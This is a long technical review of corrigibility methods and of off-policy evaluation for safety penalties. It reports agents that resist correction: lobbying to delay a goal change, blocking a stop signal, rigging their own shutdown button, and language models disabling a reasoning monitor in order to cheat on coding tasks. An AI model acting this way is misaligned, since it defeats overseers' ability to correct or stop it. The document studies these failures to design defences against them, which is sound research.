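How much an error in the estimate matters depends on whether the agent plans with the same model that produced it. Holtman describes a learning agent that builds a model of the world and uses it both to plan and to calculate the compensating reward. If the model is wrong about the value of continuing, the agent's expectations and its compensating reward are wrong by the same amount, so it still expects to gain nothing by interfering. Holtman proves that this agent is indifferent to who controls its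 updates from the moment it is switched on, when its model may be only a guess. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generally require the calculation to use the agent's model where it differs from the true world.

The errors don't cancel if the payment comes from somewhere else, such as a separate network or a figure the designers calculated. They also don't cancel if the agent has no model and learns from the rewards it collects. With a payment of 8, such an agent can discover that blocking the signal brings in more reward over many trips than leaving it alone.

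Even exact values don't solve every problem. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and gets twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. After six steps, people change its reward to favour electric cars, but the agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for a delay. The agent never lobbied when it received the compensating reward. Without that reward it did lobby, and it delayed the change indefinitely if it had enough lobbying power.

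Holtman then let the people fight back by wrecking the machinery that makes petrol cars if the factory keeps making them for three steps after the change. The agent with the payment now lobbied at middling levels of lobbying power. It actually switches to electric cars at once, so nobody attacks. But it plans as though its goal will never change, and in that imagined future it ignores the people's request and they attack, so delaying the request also delays the attack. (With more lobbying power, it can wait and lobby against the attack itself.) The value of refusing a correction therefore includes the effects of how people would respond to the refusal.

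### Continuing from where, and in which cases?

"The value of continuing" can mean several things, and some of them give the agent new reasons to interfere. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines paying the agent what it would expect to earn by continuing from the point where someone can press the button. Suppose a supervisor holds the robot at the door for one step before deciding whether to stop it. Continuing from there is worth 8.1, but a robot that dodges the supervisor can expect 9. A payment of 8.1 leaves the robot 0.9 worse off than dodging would, so it still has a reason to dodge.

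The version that Soares and colleagues analyse uses the average task reward over the cases in which nobody presses the button. They show that an agent can exploit this. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average over those cases is 10, and the agent can expect to receive 10 even when the coin lands tails. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what would have happened without the press might fix the problem, but leave the details to future work. The flaw is a problem for anyone working from records, because an average over uncorrected runs is the easiest value to calculate. Armstrong points out that even this average is undefined if the agent is certain that the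 press is coming, because the cases without a press then have zero probability.

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer one way to stop an agent from rigging the comparison. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to anyone wearing one, so it gives everybody a wristband. They change the condition for the reward from "has a wristband" to "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID", which the robot can't influence. The new condition again refers to a policy that the robot doesn't run, and checking everyone would earn it a poor score. They concede that the method doesn't suit cases where people want real control, because the reward depends on what would have happened under the default policy, not on what people actually did.

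Even a correct compensating reward gives the agent no reason to maintain anything it will need only after a correction. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery it controls stop on command. Holtman found that the factory agent skipped maintenance on its electric-car equipment, which then broke. The remedy was a large penalty whenever the value of pursuing the electric-car goal fell below a threshold. This penalty resembles attainable utility preservation, and it depends on the value of another policy that the agent isn't running.

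### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

Designers can try to keep an agent from learning about interruptions instead of compensating it with extra reward for them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it in. A robot that counts the lost rewards has more reason to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

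Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a brief change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions then depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, which Turner and colleagues used for their auxiliary values, is off-policy. It updates its estimates using the value of the best action in the next state, even when the robot does something else there, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimated value of going outside. Sarsa, another learning rule, uses the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced one, so the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's own uninterrupted policy.

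Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an agent ignores interruptions depends on which next action the update uses, not on whether the algorithm is labelled off-policy. The corrected Sarsa is still on-policy in the sense that it evaluates the robot's current policy, yet it ignores interruptions as Q-learning does. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward give the agent a reason to avoid interruptions, because any reward lost to an interruption lowers that total. However, Langlois and Everitt also note that an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

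Safe interruptibility removes the compensating reward, but people keep cutting short the runs from which the agent has to learn the value of continuing. As with attainable utility preservation, the proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If people always stopped a robot at the edge of a cliff, it would never learn what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some presses of the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. One of their schedules allows this probability to be as high as 1/log t at step t, still about 7 per cent after a million steps.

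### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which he revised in August 2026, does not need an exact balance. It gives every action two versions, one that refuses any update arriving during the action and one that accepts it. Refusing carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on preventing update requests.

Both versions earn the reward for refusing described earlier. It is a Q-value under the original goal, on the assumption that the agent keeps that goal afterwards, and δ is the small bonus for accepting:

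reward(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

reward(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, because the Q-value already counts the future. It receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward by tampering with the system that calculates it. With δ = 0.5 and the numbers from the stop-signal example, the robot faces these values:

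| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | Transformed, refuse | Transformed, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Block the signal, then go round | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes round and refuses to stop. If the designers only banned refusal, it would block the signal, because doing so is worth 8.8 to it rather than 4.5. With the transformed reward, it goes round and agrees to stop.

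An error in the Q-value shifts both versions of an action equally, so it can't make refusing more attractive than accepting, which is an advantage over utility indifference. But an error can still change which action the robot takes. If the estimate for going round is more than 0.2 too low, the robot blocks the signal and chooses to accept requests, which can no longer arrive. The robot could make this error if it learned from accepted requests as if it had refused them, because that would pull the estimate for going round down towards 4.5. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so loses it no reward, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always loses the agent some reward.

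### A million steps and ten refusals

Outside toy environments, a neural network has to estimate the Q-value. Hudson uses an actor-critic design, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts their value. He recommends that the two parts share most of the network, so that the critic's predictions draw on the same information as the actor's choices.

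On most steps no update request arrives, so the version of the agent that would accept one and the version that would refuse it reach the same outcome. The critic can therefore use each of these steps to improve its estimates for both versions. The value of refusing is hard to estimate on steps when a request does arrive, because an agent that has learned to accept gives the critic no refusals to learn from.

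Hudson addresses this by letting the agent's choice to accept a request take effect only with some probability during training, so that some requests are refused anyway. In the main text, this probability falls as training proceeds, which would leave the finished agent accepting least often. It should rise instead to serve the method's purpose. Suppose training lasts 1,000,000 steps, a request arrives every 1,000 steps, and 1 per cent of requests are refused. Of the 1,000 steps with a request, only about 10 would show what refusal leads to.

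If nothing special happens after a refusal, ten examples may be enough, because the critic can also learn from the 999,000 steps without a request. But if people react by cutting the power or calling for help, the critic can learn this only from those ten examples. Suppose the value after a refusal varies with a standard deviation of 3. Even if all ten refusals happened in the same state, their average would have a standard error of about 0.95, nearly five times the 0.2 difference between going round and blocking the signal. Carrying out 10 per cent of refusals would supply a hundred examples, but the agent would then ignore one genuine request in ten.

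### Two gridworlds and a prompt

In Hudson's first gridworld, an agent must cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile triggers a shutdown 90 per cent of the time. One tile is an official shutdown channel, whose requests the agent can refuse, and the other is unofficial. The agent can disable each tile with a button. It should disable only the unofficial tile and accept a shutdown from the official one. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed reward accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, close to the maximum, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary actor-critic agents. Giving the ordinary agents a large reward for shutting down raised their rate only to 9 per cent. Agents that could not refuse requests disabled the official channel in 62.5 per cent of runs.

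The other gridworld rewards an agent for picking fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update, and accepting it replaces the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed reward accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted one in about 5 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to leave supervised fruit alone. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance dropped to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce.

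These results show that the transformed reward produces the intended behaviour when the critic has good data, as Hudson ensured it did here. In the shutdown world, the agents began with 512 episodes in which every action refused shutdown. In the fruit world, they began with 131,072 episodes without any updates, and refusing an update there lets the agent carry on as before. Nobody in either world reacts to a refusal. Hudson reports what the agents did, but not how close the critic's estimates came to the true values.

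He also tested three language models on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat, but they could disable it. When the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually doing so, the share of runs in which they disabled it fell from 73 to 1 per cent. This tests whether models follow such an instruction. It doesn't show whether anyone can estimate the value of refusing, because the prompt stated the goal and no critic estimated any values.

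Hudson is also concerned that the critic, which is trained to make accurate predictions, could become more accurate by steering the actor towards actions with predictable results. For example, it might undervalue going round because people's reactions to a refusal are hard to predict, and so favour blocking the signal. He proposes having two critics compete, with one's gain being the other's loss. Each would still benefit from being more accurate than its rival, but not from making the task easier for both. The competition doesn't add any examples of refusal, so two critics trained on the same ten could still share the same error. Hudson's experiments don't test competing critics.

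## How is the value of an unrun policy estimated from recorded behaviour?

Hospitals have much the same problem as a critic with only ten examples of refusals. Doctors favour some treatments, so few patients in the records received any others. Statisticians have several ways to estimate the value of a rarely used treatment from such records, and any of them could supply the estimates for a safety penalty.

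A hospital has records of 100 patients. Its doctors gave drug A to 80 of them, who improved by 1 point on average, and drug B to the other 20, who improved by 0 on average. The hospital wants to know how patients would do under a new policy that gives B to a random 90 per cent of them and A to the rest. The average improvement across all the records, 0.8, is the value of the doctors' policy. If the recorded averages for each drug are accurate, the value of the new policy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

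Importance sampling reaches this answer by reweighting the patients. Each patient's importance weight is the probability of the recorded drug under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

weight(A) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

weight(B) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

estimate = (80 × 0.125 × 1 + 20 × 4.5 × 0) / 100 = 0.1

This requires the probability that the doctors would choose each drug, but no model of what the drugs do. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some chance. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are correct, but a hospital has to estimate them, and errors introduce bias. The designers of an AI agent can avoid this problem by logging the exact probability of every action the agent takes.

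The variance comes from the large weights. Suppose the doctors choose B with probability 0.2, but by chance only 15 of the 100 patients get it. The weights then add up to 78 instead of 100. This shortfall hardly matters while B's outcome is 0, and the estimate is 0.106. But if we add 20 to every outcome, the true value becomes 20.1 and the estimate from the same patients is 15.7. Self-normalised importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, and gives 20.14. It has a small bias that disappears as the data grow. The choice of estimator matters for penalties because they often compare large values, such as the 20 and 18.5 of the jar job.

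### Adding a second decision

Now suppose the treatment lasts two weeks, with a choice of drug each week. Each week, the doctors still choose B with probability 0.2, and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that patients who take the same drugs do equally well and that later improvements count as much as earlier ones.

| Drugs | Patients | First week | Second week | Weight for both weeks |
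|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 64 | 1 | 1 | 0.0156 |
| A, then B | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| B, then A | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| B, then B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 20.25 |

The new policy is worth 0.1 in the first week and 0.01 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.63 in the second, for a total of 1.73.

The complete record of one patient is a trajectory. Whole-trajectory importance sampling multiplies the weights of all the decisions and applies the product to the total reward:

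V̂ = (1/n) × Σ (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H) × (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H)

Here ρ_t is the weight of the decision at step t, H is the horizon, and the sum runs over the n trajectories. The estimate is again 1.73, but four patients contribute 1.62 of it. If only three patients had happened to receive B twice, and 17 had received B then A, the estimate would be 1.33. If five had received B twice, it would be 2.14, which is more than any patient improved. Over many sets of 100 patients, the standard error is 0.79, and it increases with longer treatments.

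Precup and colleagues observed that a reward can't depend on decisions made after it. Their per-decision estimator therefore gives each reward only the weights of the decisions up to that point:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ (ρ₁r₁ + γρ₁ρ₂r₂ + … )

This is also unbiased. It reduces the standard error of the first week's part from 0.020 to 0.005, but the standard error of the total stays at 0.79 because nearly all the scatter comes from the second week of the patients who took B twice.

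Self-normalising helps more. With three such patients it gives 1.65, and with five it gives 1.78. The estimate is a weighted average of totals that patients achieved, so it can't exceed the highest of them. This keeps it stable, but it can still depend on very little data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists every weight for twelve trajectories of four decisions about when to replace an engine. The behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability each time, and the target policy was deterministic. Only one trajectory matched the target policy at all four decisions, and it had a weight of 16. The true value was 2.05. Whole-trajectory importance sampling gave 2.97, the per-decision version gave 1.84, and the self-normalised version gave 2.22, which was the total reward of that one trajectory. If none had matched, the self-normalised estimate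 would have been undefined, because it would have been zero divided by zero.

A penalty depends on the value of a particular action in a particular state, so even fewer records are useful. Precup and colleagues estimate this value from the trajectories that contain that state and action, counting from the first time the pair occurs. Only 20 of the hospital's patients started with B, so only their records can be used to estimate the value of starting with B. The estimate is 4 × 4.5 × 2 / 20 = 1.8, and it comes entirely from the same four patients.

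### Fitted Q evaluation

The direct method skips the weights and estimates the Q-function itself. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proposed the most popular version, fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, set out the steps for a task of fixed length:

1. Set the value after the last decision to zero.
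2. For each recorded state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, compute y = r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) × Q̂(s′, a′), where the sum runs over the possible next actions a′.
3. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a. Its predictions are the Q-function for this decision.
4. Go back one decision and repeat.

In the hospital, the state at the start of the second week includes the first week's drug. The regression for the second week returns the averages in the table, so under the new policy that week is worth 0.1 after A and 1.8 after B. Adding the first week's improvement gives Q(A) = 1.1 and Q(B) = 1.8, so the new policy's value is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.73. For a task with no fixed end, the same regression is repeated until the values converge.

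FQE doesn't need to know the behaviour policy, and it estimates a value for every action in every state, as a penalty requires. Its estimate is 1.73 whether three, four or five patients took B twice, partly because one patient is enough to reveal an outcome exactly in this simplified example. If outcomes varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four patients would have a standard error of 0.5, which would add about 0.4 to the error of the final estimate.

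The bias comes from the regression. Suppose the hospital's model ignores the first week's drug. It then predicts a second-week improvement of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the averages over everyone who took each drug that week. The estimate falls to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, which is less than a third of the true value. Adding more patients would not correct this error.

Hao and colleagues require that the regression can represent the true Q-function and also the result of applying step 2 to any other function it can represent. The second property is called completeness, and without it each regression can pass a new error to the one before it. They cite a proof that representing the true Q-function is not enough by itself for efficient estimation. Using a bigger network may not fix this. Uehara and colleagues point out that enlarging the set of functions can break completeness where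 it used to hold, because every added function creates new targets that the set must also contain. They add that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out records, is hard to apply to Q-functions because the records contain no true Q-values to test against.

### A learned model as a simulator

Another form of the direct method learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then runs the target policy inside it. In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) pick a starting state, draw an action from the target policy, draw the next state and reward from the model, and continue to the horizon. They repeat this many times and average the discounted total rewards.

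A fitted model suits penalties with many auxiliary rewards. FQE needs a new series of regressions for each policy and reward, whereas one model can be used for all of them if the rewards can be calculated from the simulated states. A model can also simulate doing nothing for several steps, which the off-switch example required. Rawat notes that FQE and a fitted model give the same answer when the world is small enough to count the records in a table.

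Extra simulated runs reduce the simulation's random error but not the model's errors. Some of these errors arise because standard models predict each feature of the next state separately, as if the features were independent given the current state and action. If the robot's bump always knocks down either the left jar or the right jar, each half the time, such a model would learn the two probabilities correctly but simulate no broken jars in a quarter of runs and two in another quarter. Zhang and colleagues instead predicted the features one after another, each given those before it, which improved both the models' predictions and the value estimates.

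Errors also build up, because the model predicts each state from the last one it simulated. If the target policy soon leaves the recorded states, most of the simulated run takes place where the model had little data to learn from. Uehara and colleagues compare the two direct methods and note that a model's predictions are straightforward to test on held-out records, but that when a state has many features, predicting all of them is harder than predicting a single value.

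### Correcting a model with weights

Importance sampling has high variance and the direct method can have a large bias. A doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses importance weights to correct its mistakes. For one decision, it is the average over the records of

q̂(s, π) + ρ × (r − q̂(s, a))

where q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action and q̂(s, π) is the average prediction over the target policy's choices. The bracket is the error in predicting that patient's result. Jiang and Li extended this to longer tasks by applying the correction at every decision, from last to first:

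V̂_t = v̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + γV̂_{t+1} − q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here q̂ is the estimated Q-function and v̂(s) is its average over the target policy's choices.

This method can correct the hospital's bad model, which ignores the first drug and gives 0.54. The four patients who took B twice improved by 1.6 more than predicted in the second week. Each has a weight of 20.25, so together they add 4 × 1.6 × 20.25 = 129.6. The errors for the other groups add up to −10.6, which brings the total to 119. Dividing by 100 patients gives a correction of 1.19, which raises the estimate from 0.54 to 1.73.

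With this model, the correction removes the bias but brings back most of the variance. The doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.64, compared with 0.79 for importance sampling. Suppose a better model's only error is predicting 1.8 instead of 2 for a second week of B. Its direct estimate would be 1.57 every time, while the doubly robust estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of 0.08. The weights would then multiply an error of 0.2 instead of an outcome of 2, so large weights would add much less variance.

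Jiang and Li require the records used for the correction to be separate from those used to fit the model. Otherwise a model that has memorised its records would seem to have no errors to correct.

### Two wrong models

In the calculation above the weights were correct. To see what happens when they are not, suppose the hospital wrongly believes that its doctors choose B 40 per cent of the time. These are the average estimates over many sets of records, when the true value is 1.73:

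| Estimator | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| Direct, model that ignores the first drug | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Doubly robust, model that ignores the first drug | 1.73 | 0.80 |

If the model is correct, its prediction errors average zero, so how the hospital weights them doesn't matter. If the weights are correct, the correction cancels the model's average error under the target policy, however bad the model is. If both the model and the weights are wrong, the hospital corrects real errors by the wrong amount.

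The formula for one decision makes this plain. If we write e(a) for the proportional error in the weight of action a, the bias is

Σ π(a) × e(a) × (q(a) − q̂(a))

so each term is a product of two errors, and it is zero if either error is zero. Small errors in both also produce a smaller error in the result. If a weight is 10 per cent too low and the prediction is 1 point too low, the estimate loses only 0.1 for that action. This is why Uehara and colleagues can allow both parts to be learned quite slowly. An error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records needs 16 times the data to halve, but the product of two such errors then falls to a quarter.

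Rawat tested this in a simulation with 500 trajectories, each with 16 decisions about home visits to families. When only the model or only the weights were wrong, the average error (bias) of the doubly robust estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. But with the right model and wrong weights, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 6.4, compared with 0.2 for the same type of model without any correction. When both were wrong, its bias was 1.71, compared with 0.38 for the wrong model alone. Double robustness therefore limits the average error across many datasets when either part is right, but a safety penalty has to be estimated from a single dataset, where the error can still be large.

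The two chances of being right are not independent either, because a confounder can spoil the weights and the model together.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates, from a learned simulator, FQE, self-normalised importance sampling and a self-normalised doubly robust estimator, because these methods differ in bias and variance. Agreement among the four is some reassurance, but less than if they were independent, because the doubly robust estimate reuses the values from FQE.

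*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains three FQE models for each target policy and averages them. Its doubly robust estimates use clipped weights, with an unclipped version as a check. Clipping caps the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. In the two-week example, capping the whole-trajectory weight at 10 would halve the standard error of importance sampling to 0.39, but the average estimate would drop from 1.73 to 0.91. The cap reduces the weight of patients who took B twice, which is the treatment sequence the new policy would mostly choose.

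### Weighting states instead of histories

Multiplying weights over a whole history is often wasteful. Suppose the first drug wears off completely, so every patient is in the same state at the start of the second week. A patient who then takes B has a weight of 0.5625 or 20.25 depending on the first drug, even though that drug no longer matters. Marginalised importance sampling instead weights a record by the ratio of how often the two policies reach that state and take that action. Everyone who took B in the second week then gets the same weight, 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

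For a long task with γ below 1, the weight and the estimate are

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

V̂ = average of w(s, a) × r, divided by (1 − γ)

where d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time in which the target policy is in state s and takes action a, and d^D(s, a) is the share of such cases in the records.

The saving depends on the state containing everything that affects future outcomes. In the original example, the first drug did affect them. If the hospital left it out of the state and used these weights, it would get 0.54, the same wrong answer as the model that ignored that drug.

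The ratio w also has to be estimated, even when the behaviour policy is known, because it depends on how the world responds to each policy. The target policy's visits to any state must equal the visits from trajectories that start there plus the arrivals from other states. Uehara and colleagues describe methods that search for weights that give the records this balance, by minimising the largest violation across a set of test functions. The estimate is biased if the candidate weights don't include the right ones or if there are too few test functions to detect a bad choice. Thin coverage still causes variance, because states that the target policy visits often but the records rarely contain get large weights.

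*DualDICE* (2019) finds the ratio by solving a simpler problem. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.) It learns a function ν(s, a) that minimises

½ × E_D[ x(s, a)² ] − (1 − γ) × E[ ν(s₀, a₀) ]

with x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ × E[ ν(s′, a′) ]

where E_D is an average over the records, and the target policy chooses a₀ and a′. If we think of x as a reward, ν is its Q-function under the target policy. The second term is then the average of x over the states and actions that policy visits. For each state and action, the expression to minimise is therefore ½ × d^D × x² − d^π × x, and the lowest point is at x = d^π/d^D, exactly the ratio we want.

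This calculation does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities. According to *GenDICE* (2020), an earlier method required all the records to come from a single known policy. That would rule out most logs of a learning agent, whose policy changes throughout training, unless the designers treated the mixture of policies as one policy. *DualDICE* removed this requirement but works only for γ below 1, while *GenDICE* also covers γ = 1. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) aims to fit these ratios without the completeness condition that causes problems for FQE.

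Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, combine the ratio with an estimated Q-function in a doubly robust formula called double reinforcement learning:

V̂ = E[ q̂(s₀, π) ] + average of ŵ(s, a) × (r + γq̂(s′, π) − q̂(s, a)), divided by (1 − γ)

With enough data, the estimator converges to the policy's true value if either the estimated ratio or the estimated Q-function converges to its own true value. It doesn't multiply weights over a history, but it relies fully on the recorded state being complete.

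### When the target policy has to be learned too

So far the hospital has known which policy it wanted to evaluate. Doing nothing is also a known policy. But relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus all depend on the value of a best policy, and the agent has to find that policy from the same limited records.

In FQE, step 2 averages the estimated values of the next actions, while Q-learning takes the highest of them. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates gives a result that is too high on average, even if the noise has no bias, because the highest estimate tends to belong to an action whose value the agent has overestimated. If two actions are both worth 20 and their estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 0.7, the higher estimate averages 20.4. With ten such actions, the highest averages 21.1.

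The excess then enters the estimate for the previous step, where the agent takes another maximum. If every maximum adds b, the total excess in a Q-value approaches γb/(1 − γ), which is 9b for γ = 0.9 and 249b for the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. This is a worst case, because averaging over many updates reduces the noise, but it shows why long-run values are especially prone to overestimation.

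An equal excess in both of the values a penalty compares would cancel, but a well-behaved agent knows the safe states much better than the others. Return to the robot and suppose it has two equally good ways to carry jars. After waiting, its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the maximum raises 20 to 20.06. After cutting through, which it has rarely done, the standard deviation is 2 and the maximum raises 18.5 to 19.63. The penalty shrinks from 1.5 to 0.43, and the robot cuts through. (A learner that starts every estimate at zero can err in the other direction for actions it has never tried.)

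The agent could choose the auxiliary policy with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other. Jiang and Li require this separation for importance sampling and doubly robust estimates whenever the target policy comes from data. Splitting the data removes the upward bias in the estimate of the chosen policy's value, but that policy may not be the best one. Suppose the robot has learned only a clumsy way of carrying jars, worth 12 with all the jars intact and 11.1 after it cuts through. The penalty is then 0.9 instead of 1.5. Dividing by the scale would correct the penalty in this example, but not if the robot were clumsy only after breaking jars.

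The records may also not show which policy is best. Rawat describes an analysis of 138 children in a trial of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Under the fitted rule, some children would start with medication and others with behavioural therapy, but every 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two starting treatments included zero. When actions have nearly equal values, the usual formulas for confidence intervals can fail, because a tiny change in the data can change which action has the highest estimate.

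When coverage is poor, Steier recommends evaluating policies instead of trying to improve them. A designer could do this by fixing the auxiliary policies in advance, such as a jar-carrying routine that already works, and estimating their values with FQE, which would avoid the need for a maximum. However, the penalty would then cover only damage that affects those policies, and would miss the loss of anything that only a better policy could have used.

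## How much data does an estimate need as the task gets longer?

In the hospital's two-week treatment, nearly all of the importance-sampling estimate came from 4 patients out of 100. Safety penalties usually have to look more than two decisions ahead. The version of attainable utility preservation that passed every grid-world test planned nine steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.996, a reward 250 steps away still counts more than a third as much as an immediate one. The data an estimate needs can grow exponentially with the horizon or much more slowly, depending on what the designers can assume about the world.

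### Nine no-ops in a row

Suppose an agent has five actions, one of which is doing nothing, and its records come from a policy that picks each action with equal probability. We want to estimate the value of doing nothing for nine steps. On average, only one episode in 5⁹, or 1,953,125, begins with nine no-ops. Importance sampling gives each such episode a weight of 1,953,125 and all others a weight of zero.

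Suppose the true value is 10. In 4,000 random episodes, the number Turner and colleagues' agents had, the chance of finding at least one that qualifies is about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is therefore 0 in 99.8 per cent of datasets and about 4,900 in nearly all the others. These average to 10, so the estimate is unbiased but unusable.

The same calculation works for any pair of policies. The weight of a whole trajectory averages 1, so its variance is its average square minus 1. If each policy chooses in the same way in every state, the weights at different steps are independent, and the average square is

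E[(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H)²] = m^H, with m = Σ π(a)² / b(a)

where b(a) is the behaviour policy's probability of action a, and the sum runs over the actions. If the two policies are identical, m is 1. Otherwise it is larger, and the variance grows exponentially. For doing nothing, m = 1/0.2 = 5.

A smaller difference between the policies only delays the problem. Suppose there are two actions, and the target policy takes the first one 90 per cent of the time, while the policy that collected the data took each half the time. Then m = 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64, and after 20 steps the average square is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. A common rule of thumb divides the number of recorded episodes by this figure to estimate how many runs of the target policy they are worth. A million recorded episodes are worth about 7,100 runs if the task lasts 10 steps, but only about 50 if it lasts 20. Few of the 20-step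 records resemble what the target policy would do, since it takes the first action at least 18 times in about two thirds of its episodes, and the policy that collected the data did so in only about one in 5,000.

Such a dataset can also make the estimate seem much more precise than it is, because the rare episodes with large weights may all be missing and the remaining weights vary little. A 20-step episode with ten of each action has a weight of 0.00004, while the largest possible weight is about 127,000.

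At longer horizons, the estimates can become meaningless. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested importance sampling on simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Although 90 per cent of the recorded actions came from the target policy and the rest were random, the multiplied ratios still became either vanishingly small or extremely large. The chance that 1,000 such actions in a row all come from the target policy is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the values often became too large for the computer's number format and turned into infinity. The paper recommends being highly sceptical of any conclusion drawn at that point.

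### A limit for every estimator

Discounting helps because it shrinks distant rewards as their weights grow. In a task with no fixed end, the reward at step t adds roughly γ^(2t) × m^t to the variance of per-decision importance sampling, so the total variance is finite only if γ² × m is below 1. γ would have to be below 0.78 for the 90 per cent policy and below 0.45 for the policy of doing nothing. At a γ below 0.45, a reward three steps away counts for less than a tenth of its undiscounted value.

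The problem also limits cleverer methods. Kallus and Uehara derive the lowest error that any regular estimator can reach with large amounts of data. (An estimator is regular, roughly, if changes in the world too small to detect don't throw it off.) If the future can depend on the whole history, their bound contains the same products of weights, and it becomes infinite when the weights grow faster than discounting shrinks them. This applies even to doubly robust estimators with a perfect model, because the model can't predict the random part of an outcome, and the weights multiply that part.

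The limit disappears if the designers can make stronger assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, points out that a moderately large set of uniformly random data should intuitively be enough to evaluate any policy, even though importance sampling needs exponentially many episodes. This intuition is correct when different episodes pass through the same states.

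Suppose a jar is moving along a belt and will fall off after nine steps if the robot, which is standing at the door, does nothing. An estimator can reconstruct this sequence by joining single steps from different episodes, so it doesn't need an episode with nine no-ops. One no-op with the robot at the door and the jar at the third position shows how the jar gets from the third position to the fourth, whatever the robot did earlier. If the records contain 100 visits to each of the nine states, the robot does nothing on about 20 of the visits to each state, which gives the estimator about 20 examples of every step.

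Kallus and Uehara prove that this can work for a task with no fixed end. Their best achievable squared error is

E[ w(s)² × ρ² × (r + γv(s′) − q(s, a))² ] / n

where w(s) is how much more often the target policy visits a state than the data do, ρ is the weight of one action, and n is the number of recorded steps. The bracket is the random part of one step's outcome. Nothing in the formula multiplies weights over time. Longer episodes even help, because each one adds more steps, and a single very long episode can be enough.

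This result holds only if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next and the world follows the same rules at every step. If the rules change over time, an estimator can combine records only from the same step of different episodes. The error then falls with the number of episodes instead of the number of steps, and the bound can still be infinite. In a single long run, the influence of earlier states also has to fade, or successive records would add little new information.

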